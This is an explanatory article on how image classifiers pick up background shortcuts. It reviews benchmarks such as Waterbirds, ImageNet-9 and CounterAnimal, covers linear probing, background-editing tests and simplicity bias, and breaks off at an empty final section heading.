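# Background shortcuts in learned image representations and how probing detects them

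## Backgrounds as shortcuts, and what probing a latent code means

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cow" or "camel", to a photograph. Its developers collect labelled photographs and adjust the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. Anything in the pictures that helps match the labels can shape the weights, including the background. People mostly photograph cows in green pastures or barns and camels in deserts, as Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues note in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023). A classifier could therefore label such photographs quite well by the colour of the ground.

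The background here means every pixel outside the labeled object. Its link with the label is a spurious correlation, a statistical regularity that holds in the training photographs but may fail elsewhere. It does not define the class, since a cow on a beach is still a cow. The background becomes a shortcut when a model uses it to make a prediction. A camel's hump, by contrast, is a core feature, because it belongs to the animal and helps define the class. Researchers can look for shortcuts in a model's predictions. They can also probe the model, which means examining the numbers it computes on the way to those predictions.

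### Early evidence

The worry predates today's neural networks. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of twelve computer vision collections to identify which collection a new image came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing, although most of the collections aimed to sample the visual world as widely as possible. Car classifiers also did worse outside the collection they had trained on, averaging 53.4% on test images from that collection and 27.5% on the others. Backgrounds explain only part of the differences between collections. When Torralba and Efros cropped cars out of their surroundings, a classifier could still identify which of five collections they came from 61% of the time, because one collection favoured side views and another racing cars, for example.

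Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether people would notice that it relied on the background. They chose 20 training photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light patch at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. Of 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, 10 trusted the classifier after seeing ten of its predictions. After they also saw which parts of each image had driven the prediction, only 3 trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow or background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

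Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, studied background shortcuts in ordinary photographs. They showed pictures of cows to a commercial tagging service. Its top label for a cow on an alpine pasture was "cow", but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "beach" and not "cow". These examples are anecdotal, but the main experiment was systematic. It used camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by an animal's heat or movement, so every picture from one camera has nearly the same background. A network trained on pictures from ten locations misclassified 19% of new pictures from those locations and 41% of pictures from nine unfamiliar ones. The mix of species was similar in both sets, so it probably does not explain the gap.

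Backgrounds probably do not explain the whole gap between familiar and new locations either. When Beery and her colleagues cropped each picture to the animal, the error fell to 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones, a slightly wider relative gap than with the uncropped pictures. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also change from place to place, and a crop still contains a little of the surroundings. Researchers still test recognition across regions on these images, for example in *WildIng* (2026).

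### The Waterbirds benchmark

Studying the background separately requires controlling it, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues did in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) with a dataset called Waterbirds. They started from a collection of bird photographs that includes an exact outline of each bird. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and grebes, "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". Then they cut the birds out and pasted them onto scenes of water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo forest or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type were placed on the matching background and 5% on the other.

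Two labels and two scenes make four groups. The dataset's paper gives the total of 4,795 training images and the size of the smallest group, 56. *ExMap* (2024) lists all four counts, which add up to that total:

| | Land scene | Water scene |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that responds only to the scene, answering "landbird" for land and "waterbird" for water, would get 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 images right, or 95.0%. It would get all 240 images in the two conflict groups wrong, because their backgrounds point to the wrong label. These errors barely lower the average, so Sagawa and colleagues also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the model handles worst, which is 0% for this classifier.

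In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so the rare groups have enough images to measure accuracy reliably. The scene-only classifier's plain average accuracy on that set would be 50%. Sagawa and colleagues instead weight each group by its share of the training set, so their "average" still reflects data in which birds and scenes mostly match.

They then trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, in the standard way, by minimising the average error on the training set. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. This beat the scene-only classifier by about two points on average and by sixty on the worst group, so the network had learned a good deal about birds, but it still misclassified two in five images in its worst group. When they stopped the training after a single pass through the images, the figures were 93.8% and 6.7%,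 very close to those of a classifier that ignores the bird.

The dataset has faults that affect how literally to take these numbers. In *MaskTune*, Asgari, Khani and colleagues (2022) found that some of the background scenes already contained birds, so a picture labelled "landbird" could also show a waterbird. They also found landbirds with the wrong label, which they attributed to similar species names. A list of the same species in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) suggests how this could happen. It marks the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as water birds, although they live on land. All three names contain the letters "tern", which is also the name of a waterbird.

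After Asgari and colleagues corrected both faults, standard training reached 80.8% on the worst group, which they compare with the original 60%. The corrections may not account for the whole rise, because the details of training also change the figure a lot. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) reports 68.8% for standard training on Waterbirds, and *ExMap* reports 76.8%. The scenes are also less clear-cut than the arithmetic above assumes. *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021) reports that some "water" pictures show a tiny pond that mostly reflects the surrounding trees. A real scene-only classifier would therefore score somewhat below 95%.

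Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best corrective method often differs from one such benchmark to another. Waterbirds is still widely used. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses it to test models including one that takes both images and text, whose prompt includes an instruction to ignore the background. Other tests, such as ImageNet-9, change the backgrounds of everyday photographs.

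### When context is legitimate evidence

Context is often good evidence, so a model that uses it is not always making a mistake. For example, a birdwatcher who sees a distant blur on the open sea is right to guess that it is a gull.

The Waterbirds counts show that whether the background is useful evidence depends on where the model is used. Suppose that the bird in a photograph is too blurred to recognise but the water behind it is clear. If birds and backgrounds occur in the same proportions as in the training set, 1,057 of the 1,241 birds over water are waterbirds, so guessing "waterbird" is right 85% of the time. The same guess over land is right less than 2% of the time, so ignoring the background would discard evidence. The test set contains the same kind of photographs, but waterbirds make up 22% of the birds over both water and land, so the background carries no information about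 the label.

Which feature counts as core also depends on the task. If the task were to label images "forest" or "lake", the trees would be the core feature and the bird would be a distraction. Torralba and Efros made a similar point about whole datasets, arguing that it makes little sense to call a picture of the visual world unbiased without specifying the observer and the task.

Izmailov and colleagues call a feature spurious if it predicts the label without being causally related to it. This definition works well for birds pasted onto backgrounds, but less well for natural photographs, where a duck is on the lake largely because it is a duck. For natural photographs, it seems safer to ask whether the background is part of what the label means, and whether its link with the label will hold where the model will be used. If a biologist will only ever use the same ten camera traps, it may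 do no harm for the model to rely on which animals visit which clearing, but this becomes a fault if she moves the cameras.

### Encoders, representations and linear probes

A digital photograph is a list of numbers. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, with three colour values per pixel, it has 150,528 of them. An encoder is the part of a model that turns this list into another, usually much shorter one, called the representation or latent code. In symbols, h = φ(x), where x is the image, φ is the encoder and h is a vector, an ordered list of numbers. For the ResNet-50 in the study by Darbinyan and colleagues, h has 2,048 entries. In an ordinary classifier, a last layer then computes the label from h.

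The entries of h are learned in training, with no meanings assigned in advance, so a researcher has to test whether they encode the background. The simplest test is a linear probe. The researcher freezes the encoder's weights, runs the encoder on images whose backgrounds she knows, and records the vectors. She then fits one weight for each entry so that the weighted sum is above a cut-off for water scenes and below it for land scenes. Finally, she checks the probe on images not used in the fitting.

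An invented example with three numbers per image shows how this works:

| Image | Representation | First + second | First − second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird, forest | (1, 3, 4) | 4 | −2 |
| Landbird, lake | (3, 5, 7) | 8 | −2 |
| Waterbird, forest | (3, 1, 5) | 4 | 2 |
| Waterbird, lake | (5, 3, 2) | 8 | 2 |

No single entry is enough to identify the scene. The first is 3 for one of the lake pictures and also for one of the forest pictures, and the second is ambiguous in the same way. The third might be something like brightness. But the sum of the first two entries is 8 for every lake and 4 for every forest, so a probe with weights 1, 1 and 0 and a cut-off of 6 classifies the scene without error. A probe with weights 1, −1 and 0 and a cut-off of 0 classifies the bird just as well. Adding 2 to each of the first two entries changes the background from forest to lake while keeping the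 same bird. A direction along which one recognisable property varies, like this one, is called a concept direction.

### Presence, decodability and reliance

Studies of background shortcuts make three different claims, and evidence for one of them is often not evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that background information is present in the representation. This is true if any rule, however complicated, could recover the background from h better than guessing. Decodability is more specific, because it means that a probe of a stated kind can recover the background. A linear probe's failure therefore does not prove that the information is absent. Suppose an encoder gives forests the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and lakes the vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The sign of the product of the two entries always identifies the scene, but no weighted sum with a cut-off, which is what a linear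 probe uses, can separate forests from lakes.

In practice, the gap may often be small. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) compared linear and nonlinear probes on three frozen encoders, with Waterbirds among its datasets, and found that some linear methods separated concepts as well as the nonlinear ones. Darbinyan and colleagues likewise report that a linear layer predicts both bird type and background well from the encoders they tested. A high probe score also has limits, which control experiments can reveal.

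To say that a model relies on the background is to make a causal claim, that its output would change if the background changed and the bird stayed the same. The table of invented vectors shows why a probe cannot establish whether this is true. Suppose the model's last layer subtracts the second entry from the first. The background can then be decoded perfectly but has no effect on the answer. If the last layer instead adds the two entries, the answer depends only on the background. If it uses only the first entry, with a cut-off of 3, it classifies both matching pictures correctly, and both conflicting pictures fall exactly on the cut-off. The representation is the same in all three cases, so any probe fitted to it gets the same score.

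Real networks can behave similarly. Izmailov and colleagues refitted only the last layer of the network that had scored 68.8% on the worst group, using images in which all four groups were equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose to 91.1%. The encoder had not changed, so the background was exactly as decodable as before, but most of the model's errors on conflicting images were gone.

To show that a network relies on the background, an experimenter has to change the background, in the image or in the representation, and observe the output. *ExMap* reports a simple version of this test, in which removing the background and keeping the birds lowers the accuracy of a network with standard training from 98.1% to 44.2%. This is strong evidence of reliance, but the size of the drop is harder to interpret because the network saw no birds on empty backgrounds during its Waterbirds training, and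 some of the lost accuracy may come from the unfamiliarity of the images.

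## Tests that change the background of an image

The most direct way to test whether a model relies on the background is to edit the image. The researcher keeps the object's pixels, replaces or removes everything around them, and checks whether the prediction changes. But the edit both removes the original scene and leaves marks such as jagged edges, so a good test separates the effects of the two.

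### ImageNet-9

Waterbirds offers two kinds of bird and two kinds of scene. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, took the same idea to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that many image classifiers learn from. They grouped 370 of its 1,000 categories into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class, so guessing is right 11% of the time. A program called GrabCut traced the outline of each object, and the researchers then made seven edited versions of the images:

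| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Covered by a repeated strip of background | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From another image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From an image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From an image of the next class in the list |

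The main measure is the background gap, which is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Both versions contain the same objects, cut and pasted in the same way, but the background indicates the correct class only in Mixed-Same.

The gap was 6 to 14 percentage points for five models trained on all of ImageNet. For five models trained only on ImageNet's images of the nine classes, a smaller set, it was 13 to 22 points. The figures for one architecture, ResNet-50, show how much the training images matter (all in %, with the gap in points):

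| Training images | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap | Only-BG-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 | 17.8 |
| All ImageNet images of the nine classes | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 | 43.6 |
| ImageNet-9, Original | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 20.2 | 40.5 |
| ImageNet-9, Mixed-Rand | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | −0.2 | 14.6 |

The network in the last row was trained on Mixed-Rand images, whose backgrounds carry no information about the label. It has essentially no gap, as it should if the measure works. This training also lowers its accuracy on ordinary photographs, where it scores almost 13 points below the network trained on unedited ones.

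It is less clear why training on all of ImageNet shrinks the gap. Splitting the nine classes into 144 finer ones reduced it by only 2.3 points, although Xiao and colleagues had suspected that telling apart many similar categories forces a model to rely on the object. Adding more images of the same classes made no noticeable difference.

They also trained models on backgrounds alone, and these models reached about 40 to 50% accuracy on both background images and the original photographs. This shows that the scenes in ImageNet carry a lot of information about the labels, but not that a model trained on whole photographs uses that information. The last column of the table comes closer to showing this, because those networks were trained on images with objects and tested on images with only a few traces of them. Even so, a model can use only the background when the object is missing, and it may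 give the background far less weight when the object is clearly visible.

A harsher test looks for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the model predict the background's class. An object counts even if only one of the backgrounds tried has this effect, so the figure is a poor guide to how often backgrounds mislead the model in typical photographs. Some backgrounds, however, worked on many objects. The most effective insect background made a ResNet-50 classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

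Finally, they estimated how often correct classification depends on the background. For about 35% of the test images, the model classified the full photograph correctly but failed on the same object in Mixed-Rand. For about 3%, the background of the unedited photograph misled a model that would otherwise have recognised the object. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the background therefore helps classification much more often than it causes errors.

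### Why the control is a same-class paste

The ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet does 19.9 points worse on Mixed-Rand than on the original photographs. It loses 13.9 of those points on Mixed-Same, where the new background comes from the right class, so only the remaining 6.0 depend on whether the background's class matches. Without the same-class control, a reader could attribute all 19.9 points to the background's class, more than three times the 6.0 that depend on it.

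The pasting also leaks information. GrabCut can leave a thin rim of the old scene around the object, and the size of a removed rectangle is a clue because objects of some classes tend to fill more of the picture. Xiao and colleagues measured this leak with a network trained only on objects against black, which scored about 23% on background-only images, twice the rate of guessing. Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand share these flaws, so subtracting one accuracy from the other should cancel most of their effect.

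The estimate that 35% of images need their background does not control for the effects of pasting, because it compares Mixed-Rand directly with the original photographs. The network trained on ImageNet-9's unedited images loses 32 points of accuracy between those two versions, and it already loses 12 of those points on Mixed-Same. The model therefore probably fails on some of the 35% because of the pasting.

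The control can also err in the other direction, making the gap too small. "Bird" covers 52 ImageNet categories, so a same-class paste may put a penguin in a rainforest. This removes real context, but the subtraction counts the resulting drop in accuracy as an editing artefact. The gap also shrinks slightly because Mixed-Rand picks the background's class at random, so about one background in nine should match the object's class by chance.

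### Stronger and newer models

In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) tested 32 networks on 31,801 ImageNet photographs. When they painted the object white, the strongest network they tabulated still named it correctly in 5.9% of cases, compared with 0.9% for the weakest and 0.1% for guessing among the 1,000 categories. But the stronger networks also lost less accuracy when the object stayed and the background became white or a texture. Xiao and colleagues saw the same two trends on ImageNet-9. A network can evidently get better at using backgrounds while depending on them less when the object is visible.

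*Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) applies ImageNet-9 to 24 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. Each classifier's probability for a broad class is the sum of its probabilities for the ImageNet categories within that class. The paper also covers 48 models trained on ImageNet-9 itself, some with altered backgrounds, so that the models depend on the background to different degrees.

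Two other papers report all the figures needed to compute the gap. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, tested DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels, alongside their own two-stage model, iFAM. The first stage of iFAM selects the regions that seem to belong to the object, and the second stage receives only those regions. Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *LeVLJEPA*, compared InfoNCE, SigLIP and LeVLJEPA, three methods of training an encoder on images with captions. They then froze each encoder and fitted a linear classifier to its representation. InfoNCE is the method behind CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, and SigLIP is a variant of it. Both make the representations of matching images and captions more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar. LeVLJEPA doesn't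 use mismatched pairs.

| Model | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, medium size | 98.1 | 93.1 | 87.1 | 6.0 |
| DINOv2, large | 98.3 | 95.5 | 90.2 | 5.3 |
| iFAM | 97.5 | 93.5 | 91.1 | 2.4 |
| InfoNCE | 96.0 | 89.4 | 77.3 | 12.1 |
| SigLIP | 96.4 | 89.4 | 78.4 | 11.1 |
| LeVLJEPA | 97.0 | 91.0 | 79.8 | 11.3 |

The upper and lower halves of the table use different training data and test procedures, so comparisons are safest within each half. All six models score at least 96% on the original images, but their scores on Mixed-Rand differ widely.

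The gap can also rank models differently from plain accuracy. LeVLJEPA, which Kuhn and colleagues describe as more robust to backgrounds than the other two models, has higher accuracy on random backgrounds than either, but SigLIP's gap is slightly smaller. Aniraj and colleagues list gaps of 4.6 to 4.7 points for networks trained with labels. The large DINOv2 model has a larger gap but classifies more of the random-background images correctly. A model that is more accurate on both versions can still have a larger gap if it improves more on Mixed-Same, so it seems wise to report both the gap and the accuracy.

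Removing the background before classification can improve accuracy if the right region is kept. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, used a separate program to divide each image into regions and passed them to a large CLIP model one at a time. On Mixed-Rand, CLIP scored 91.9% with the whole image and 95.2% when the true label was used to choose the region. When the system chose the region without the label, accuracy was 88.6%, lower than with the whole image.

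### CounterAnimal and natural photographs

Composites look artificial, and they may miss the cues a model learned from its own training data. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, therefore built a test called CounterAnimal from unedited photographs. They downloaded 300 to 800 photographs per animal from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife, discarded the poor ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then used one CLIP model to classify each photograph by comparing it with the phrase "A photo of" followed by each of ImageNet's 1,000 category names. They kept the animals for which the model's accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, the photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the "easy" group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became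 the "hard" group. The final set covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. Over the whole set, its accuracy fell from 67.1% to 37.0%. That 30-point drop is inflated because the photographs were grouped using this model's own errors. The other CLIP models that Wang and colleagues tested are a fairer measure, and their accuracy dropped by 9 to 24 points. Larger models and models trained on carefully filtered data dropped less, but adding more data did not reliably help. Two chatbots that can read images, LLaVA and MiniGPT4, dropped by 10 and 8 points when choosing among 20 names, though their overall accuracy was much lower.

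Models trained on ImageNet dropped by 8 to 20 points. A medium-sized vision transformer dropped by 10 points when trained on ImageNet, while CLIP versions with the same architecture dropped by 14 to 21. Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to the cues in CounterAnimal. This does not establish a general ranking, because they selected those cues for their effect on a CLIP model. *From What to How* (2025) reports the opposite order on a test of whether a model can tell real members of a class from images that only contain a misleading cue. On that test, CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers.

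CounterAnimal also lacks the main strength of composites, which is that the object stays the same. The bears on grass are different bears from the ones on snow, perhaps in different poses or further from the camera. Rubinstein and colleagues checked how much this matters by cutting out the animals and placing them on plain grey. If the backgrounds caused the whole accuracy gap, it should have disappeared, but for a large CLIP model it only shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5. More than half of the gap therefore seems to come from the hard photographs being harder for reasons other than their backgrounds. The background's share may be smaller still, because the procedure also enlarged each animal to fill the frame.

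Other researchers have used the photographs to create shortcuts on purpose. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes training sets of two similar animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, in which each animal always appears on its own background, such as snow or grass. The test also includes the reverse pairings. Zaigrajew and colleagues use CounterAnimal to study changes made to the representation itself.

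*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) takes an older approach to natural photographs, sorting the images of each class by how strongly they show its common spurious cues. The gap for each class is the difference in a model's accuracy between the two ends of the ranking. The correlation of these gaps between pairs of models averages 0.69, so models trained in different ways often have large gaps on the same classes.

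### Recognition and semantic distance

Classifying backgrounds only as matched or mismatched is coarse, because mismatches vary in degree. A tree trunk and a swimming pool might both count as mismatched backgrounds for an insect usually found elsewhere, but to very different degrees. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) measured the effects of intermediate degrees of mismatch.

They needed a number for the distance between an object and a scene. The last layer of a classifier holds one list of weights for each class, and classes that look alike to the classifier tend to have weights pointing in similar directions. For classes i and j with weight vectors u<sub>i</sub> and u<sub>j</sub>, the distance is

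1 − (u<sub>i</sub> · u<sub>j</sub>) / (‖u<sub>i</sub>‖ ‖u<sub>j</sub>‖),

which is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and grows as they diverge. Bersch and her or his colleagues standardised these distances in ten classifiers and averaged them.

They then erased the original object from each of 260 scenes, used a program to fill the hole with plausible background, and pasted in objects from 918 classes. The distance is between the pasted object's class and the original object's class. They ran 35 models on the resulting 953,862 composites.

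Average accuracy fell steadily with distance for every model. The drop from the nearest classes to the farthest ranged from 9 to 19 points and averaged 14.5. But accuracy tended to rise with distance for 76 of the 260 scenes, which were more often indoor, street and other human settings than natural ones. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes create stronger expectations about what belongs in them, but they have not tested this.

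Flaws in the pasting could produce a similar pattern if distant objects were smaller or more badly cut out, but the objects' measured size, position and outline barely varied with distance. After the researchers adjusted for placement, size and the average difficulty of each scene and each cut-out, a decline of 9.9 points remained. In a separate sample, adjusting for sharp changes of colour and brightness at the object's edge made almost no difference.

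The choice of distance measure matters more. Distances taken from classifiers built on three other encoders gave a similar decline. But when the researchers used DINOv2 to measure how similar the photographs of two classes are, accuracy fell and then rose to about two points above where it began. Distances in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, also gave a U-shaped curve. The steady decline therefore holds for distances taken from classifiers, which is a narrower finding than "semantic distance" suggests.

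### Limits of changing the pixels

Composite images depend on how accurately the object is cut out. Sehwag and colleagues point out that ImageNet's bounding boxes sometimes mark only one of several ants, so removing the marked object may leave other ants in the image. Xiao and colleagues discarded images on which GrabCut failed and removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand. This makes the measurements cleaner, but it favours objects that are easy to separate from their surroundings over those like a camouflaged moth, for which context might matter most.

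A program that has learned what usually appears in photographs may fill the hole left by an object with another object, such as an insect on a flower. To avoid this, Xiao and colleagues filled the hole with repeated strips of background. Bersch and colleagues did use such a program, but a person supervised it and inspected the results.

The result also depends on what replaces the original background. In one test by Sehwag and colleagues, on the VOC12 dataset, accuracy fell from 95% to 75% on white backgrounds and to 46% on textured ones. Both edits remove the original scene completely, so the 29-point difference must come from the replacement. This means that no single figure from such a test can be treated as the model's reliance on the background.

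Composites are also often implausible. Bersch and colleagues scaled most objects to about half the width or height of the scene, so a slug appears roughly as large as an elephant. Image-editing models may produce more natural pictures. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes a benchmark that places 33 classes in settings such as water, snow, forest and desert. In a user study in its supplement, people gave the edited images an average of 4.86 out of 5 for how well they preserved the object. The edited objects could still contain small changes that people miss but a classifier detects.

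Another test leaves the scene in place and adds random noise to the misleading part. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), noise over the background of loggerhead turtles lowered accuracy by 31 to 74 points, depending on the model. This method avoids the edges left by pasting, but the noise also differs from the images the models were trained on.

Even a perfect edit would not show where in the representation the background is encoded. Suppose a network mistakes a dog for a fish when the dog appears under water. Its encoder may have recorded the dog and the water separately, with the last layer giving the water too much weight. Or the water may have changed the numbers that normally encode the dog. The prediction is the same in both cases, but refitting the last layer would be more likely to help in the first. A gap of zero also does not mean that the representation contains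 no information about the background.

Bersch and colleagues examined the internal vectors of several vision transformers, which divide an image into small patches and compute a vector for each. In some of the images the networks misclassified, many patch vectors still indicated the correct object. For one network, the correct class was among the top five answers in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that sometimes swapped the top two answers, based partly on where in the image their supporting patches lay, raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the images used to choose the rule. The representation evidently contained information about the object, but the researchers did not determine why the final answer was wrong. Testing a cause would require replacing the internal vectors instead of the pixels.

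## Theory: why training leaves the background in the representation

The more reliable the background is compared with the object, the more it helps a classifier match its training labels. A small calculation makes this precise.

### A classifier with two cues

Suppose half the birds in a collection of photographs are waterbirds, and a classifier gets two cues about each photograph. The background matches the bird's class 95% of the time, as in the Waterbirds dataset, and the bird's appearance indicates the correct class 90% of the time. Suppose also that the cues are independent within each class, so the appearance cue is wrong as often over water as over land.

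The best way to combine such cues is to give each one a weight and add the weights up. A cue that is right with probability p has the weight ln(p / (1 − p)):

- background: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94
- bird: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20

The classifier adds the weight of each cue that points to "waterbird", subtracts the weight of each cue that points to "landbird", and answers "waterbird" if the total is above zero. When the cues disagree, the background's weight is larger by 0.75, so the classifier's answer always matches the background. It is right 95% of the time in training and 0% of the time on the conflict groups, even though the bird cue is right for 90% of those images. Following the background is the correct policy on the training data, because the background is right in 68% of the disagreements. A classifier that used only the bird cue would score 90% in every group, but its training accuracy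 would be five points lower.

If the bird reading is right 97% of the time, its weight is 3.48, and it outweighs the background reading whenever the two disagree. Accuracy is then 97% in every group, so a seven-point improvement in the bird reading raises accuracy on the conflict groups from 0% to 97%. Something similar may have happened to the ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds, whose worst-group accuracy rose steeply after the first pass through the images. Real networks change less abruptly because some birds are easier to see than others.

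Unequal class sizes add a constant to the total. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1 in the Waterbirds dataset, which adds 1.20 in favour of "landbird". When the bird reading is 90% accurate, this is enough to raise the classifier's accuracy on landbirds over water to 90%, but its accuracy on waterbirds over land stays at 0%.

The background is useful even to the classifier whose bird reading is correct 97% of the time, although it never changes that classifier's answers. Developers usually train classifiers to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for each image is −ln of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The average loss therefore depends on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, as well as on how often it is correct. It is 0.135 if the classifier uses the bird alone and 0.062 if it uses both cues. Training can therefore favour keeping the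 background in the representation even when the bird alone determines every answer. The background fails to lower the loss only if the bird reading is never wrong.

### Varying the reliability of a cue

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, measured how classifiers respond as a misleading cue becomes more reliable. They blended one of ten textures into each image from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and varied how often the texture matched the object's class. They then fitted probes to predict the object's class from seven fixed representations, six from pretrained encoders and one of raw pixels. The table's second column gives the ideal weight for a texture that matches with probability p, which is ln(9p / (1 − p)) for ten classes. The other columns give the averages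 they measured on images whose texture belonged to a different class from the object.

| Texture matches object | Ideal weight | Probe names the object | Probe names the texture's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 25% | 1.10 | 55.2% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 2.20 | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 75% | 3.30 | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | Unlimited | 11.4% | 85.5% |

Every row uses the same encoders, so the differences between rows come from the data used to fit the probe. Probes get worse mainly as the share of training images whose texture matches the class rises from 75% to 100%, which removes the last contradicting examples. Degrading the training images did not help. When texture matched the class in every training image, probes fitted to degraded images identified the object in only 5.6% of cases where texture and object conflicted.

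The "early" in the paper's title refers to a second experiment, in which two networks were trained from scratch. Accuracy on conflicting images was 30.5% when the texture matched the class at the chance rate of 10% during training, and 8.8% when it matched 75% of the time. Training then continued on images whose texture strongly predicted the class. One pass through these images lowered the 30.5% to 4.7%, and after 48 passes it was zero, so starting with uninformative textures did not keep the network from later relying on texture. However, these textures are artificial, and blending a texture into a picture can obscure the object, which a background does not do.

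### Simplicity bias

In the two-cue calculation, a perfectly reliable object always beats a 95% reliable background, but trained networks do not always behave this way. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which a network ignores perfectly reliable cues in favour of a simpler, less reliable one.

They define a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify the data as well as possible from that feature alone. A feature with all positive examples above zero and all negative examples below needs one piece. A "7-slab" feature, in which the two classes alternate over seven intervals, needs six.

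In one dataset, a single-cut feature predicts the label with 95% accuracy, and many 7-slab features each predict it perfectly. Small networks trained on this data scored 94 to 95% on test images. When Shah and colleagues shuffled the single-cut feature among the test examples, accuracy fell to chance (50%), so the networks were relying on that feature alone. They were able to learn the 7-slab features, because the same networks reached 100% once the single-cut feature was removed. Accuracy on the training data was 98 to nearly 100%, above the 95% that the single-cut feature allows, so the networks seem to have memorised many of its exceptions instead of learning the 7-slab features that explain them.

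They also prove a version of the result for inputs with one single-cut coordinate, one 3-slab coordinate and many coordinates of random noise. Each of the first two predicts the label perfectly. The network has one hidden layer and fixed output weights, and its other weights start small and random. After a few steps of training, the network is almost always right, and its weight on the single-cut coordinate is roughly √d times its weight on the 3-slab coordinate, where d is the number of coordinates.

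The reason is easiest to see at the start of training. One class has the value 0 on the 3-slab coordinate, and the other has −1 or 1. If −1 and 1 are equally common, the coordinate's average is zero for both classes, so no small change to its weight helps more examples than it harms, whereas changing the simple coordinate's weight can help immediately. The loss in the theorem is zero for any example that the network classifies correctly by at least a fixed margin. The simple coordinate alone soon provides nearly all of that margin, which leaves little error from which to learn the 3-slab coordinate.

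In their test closest to photographs, Shah and colleagues used composite images with a handwritten 0 above every car and a handwritten 1 above every truck. Four standard image networks trained on these images used only the digits, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

The step from these datasets to backgrounds is a hypothesis. Shah and colleagues suggest that spurious features tend to be simple and give the background as an example, but counting the pieces of a boundary is not a practical way to measure the simplicity of "forest" or "bird". *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic images because there was no general definition of a feature. It gives a definition and a proof, again for networks with one hidden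 layer. Simplicity bias can also do harm without an obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a network can perform worse on one group than on another in balanced data just because that group is more complex for the network.

On real photographs the bias is probably weaker than in these experiments, since networks trained on Waterbirds do learn about the birds.

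### Early learning and gradient starvation

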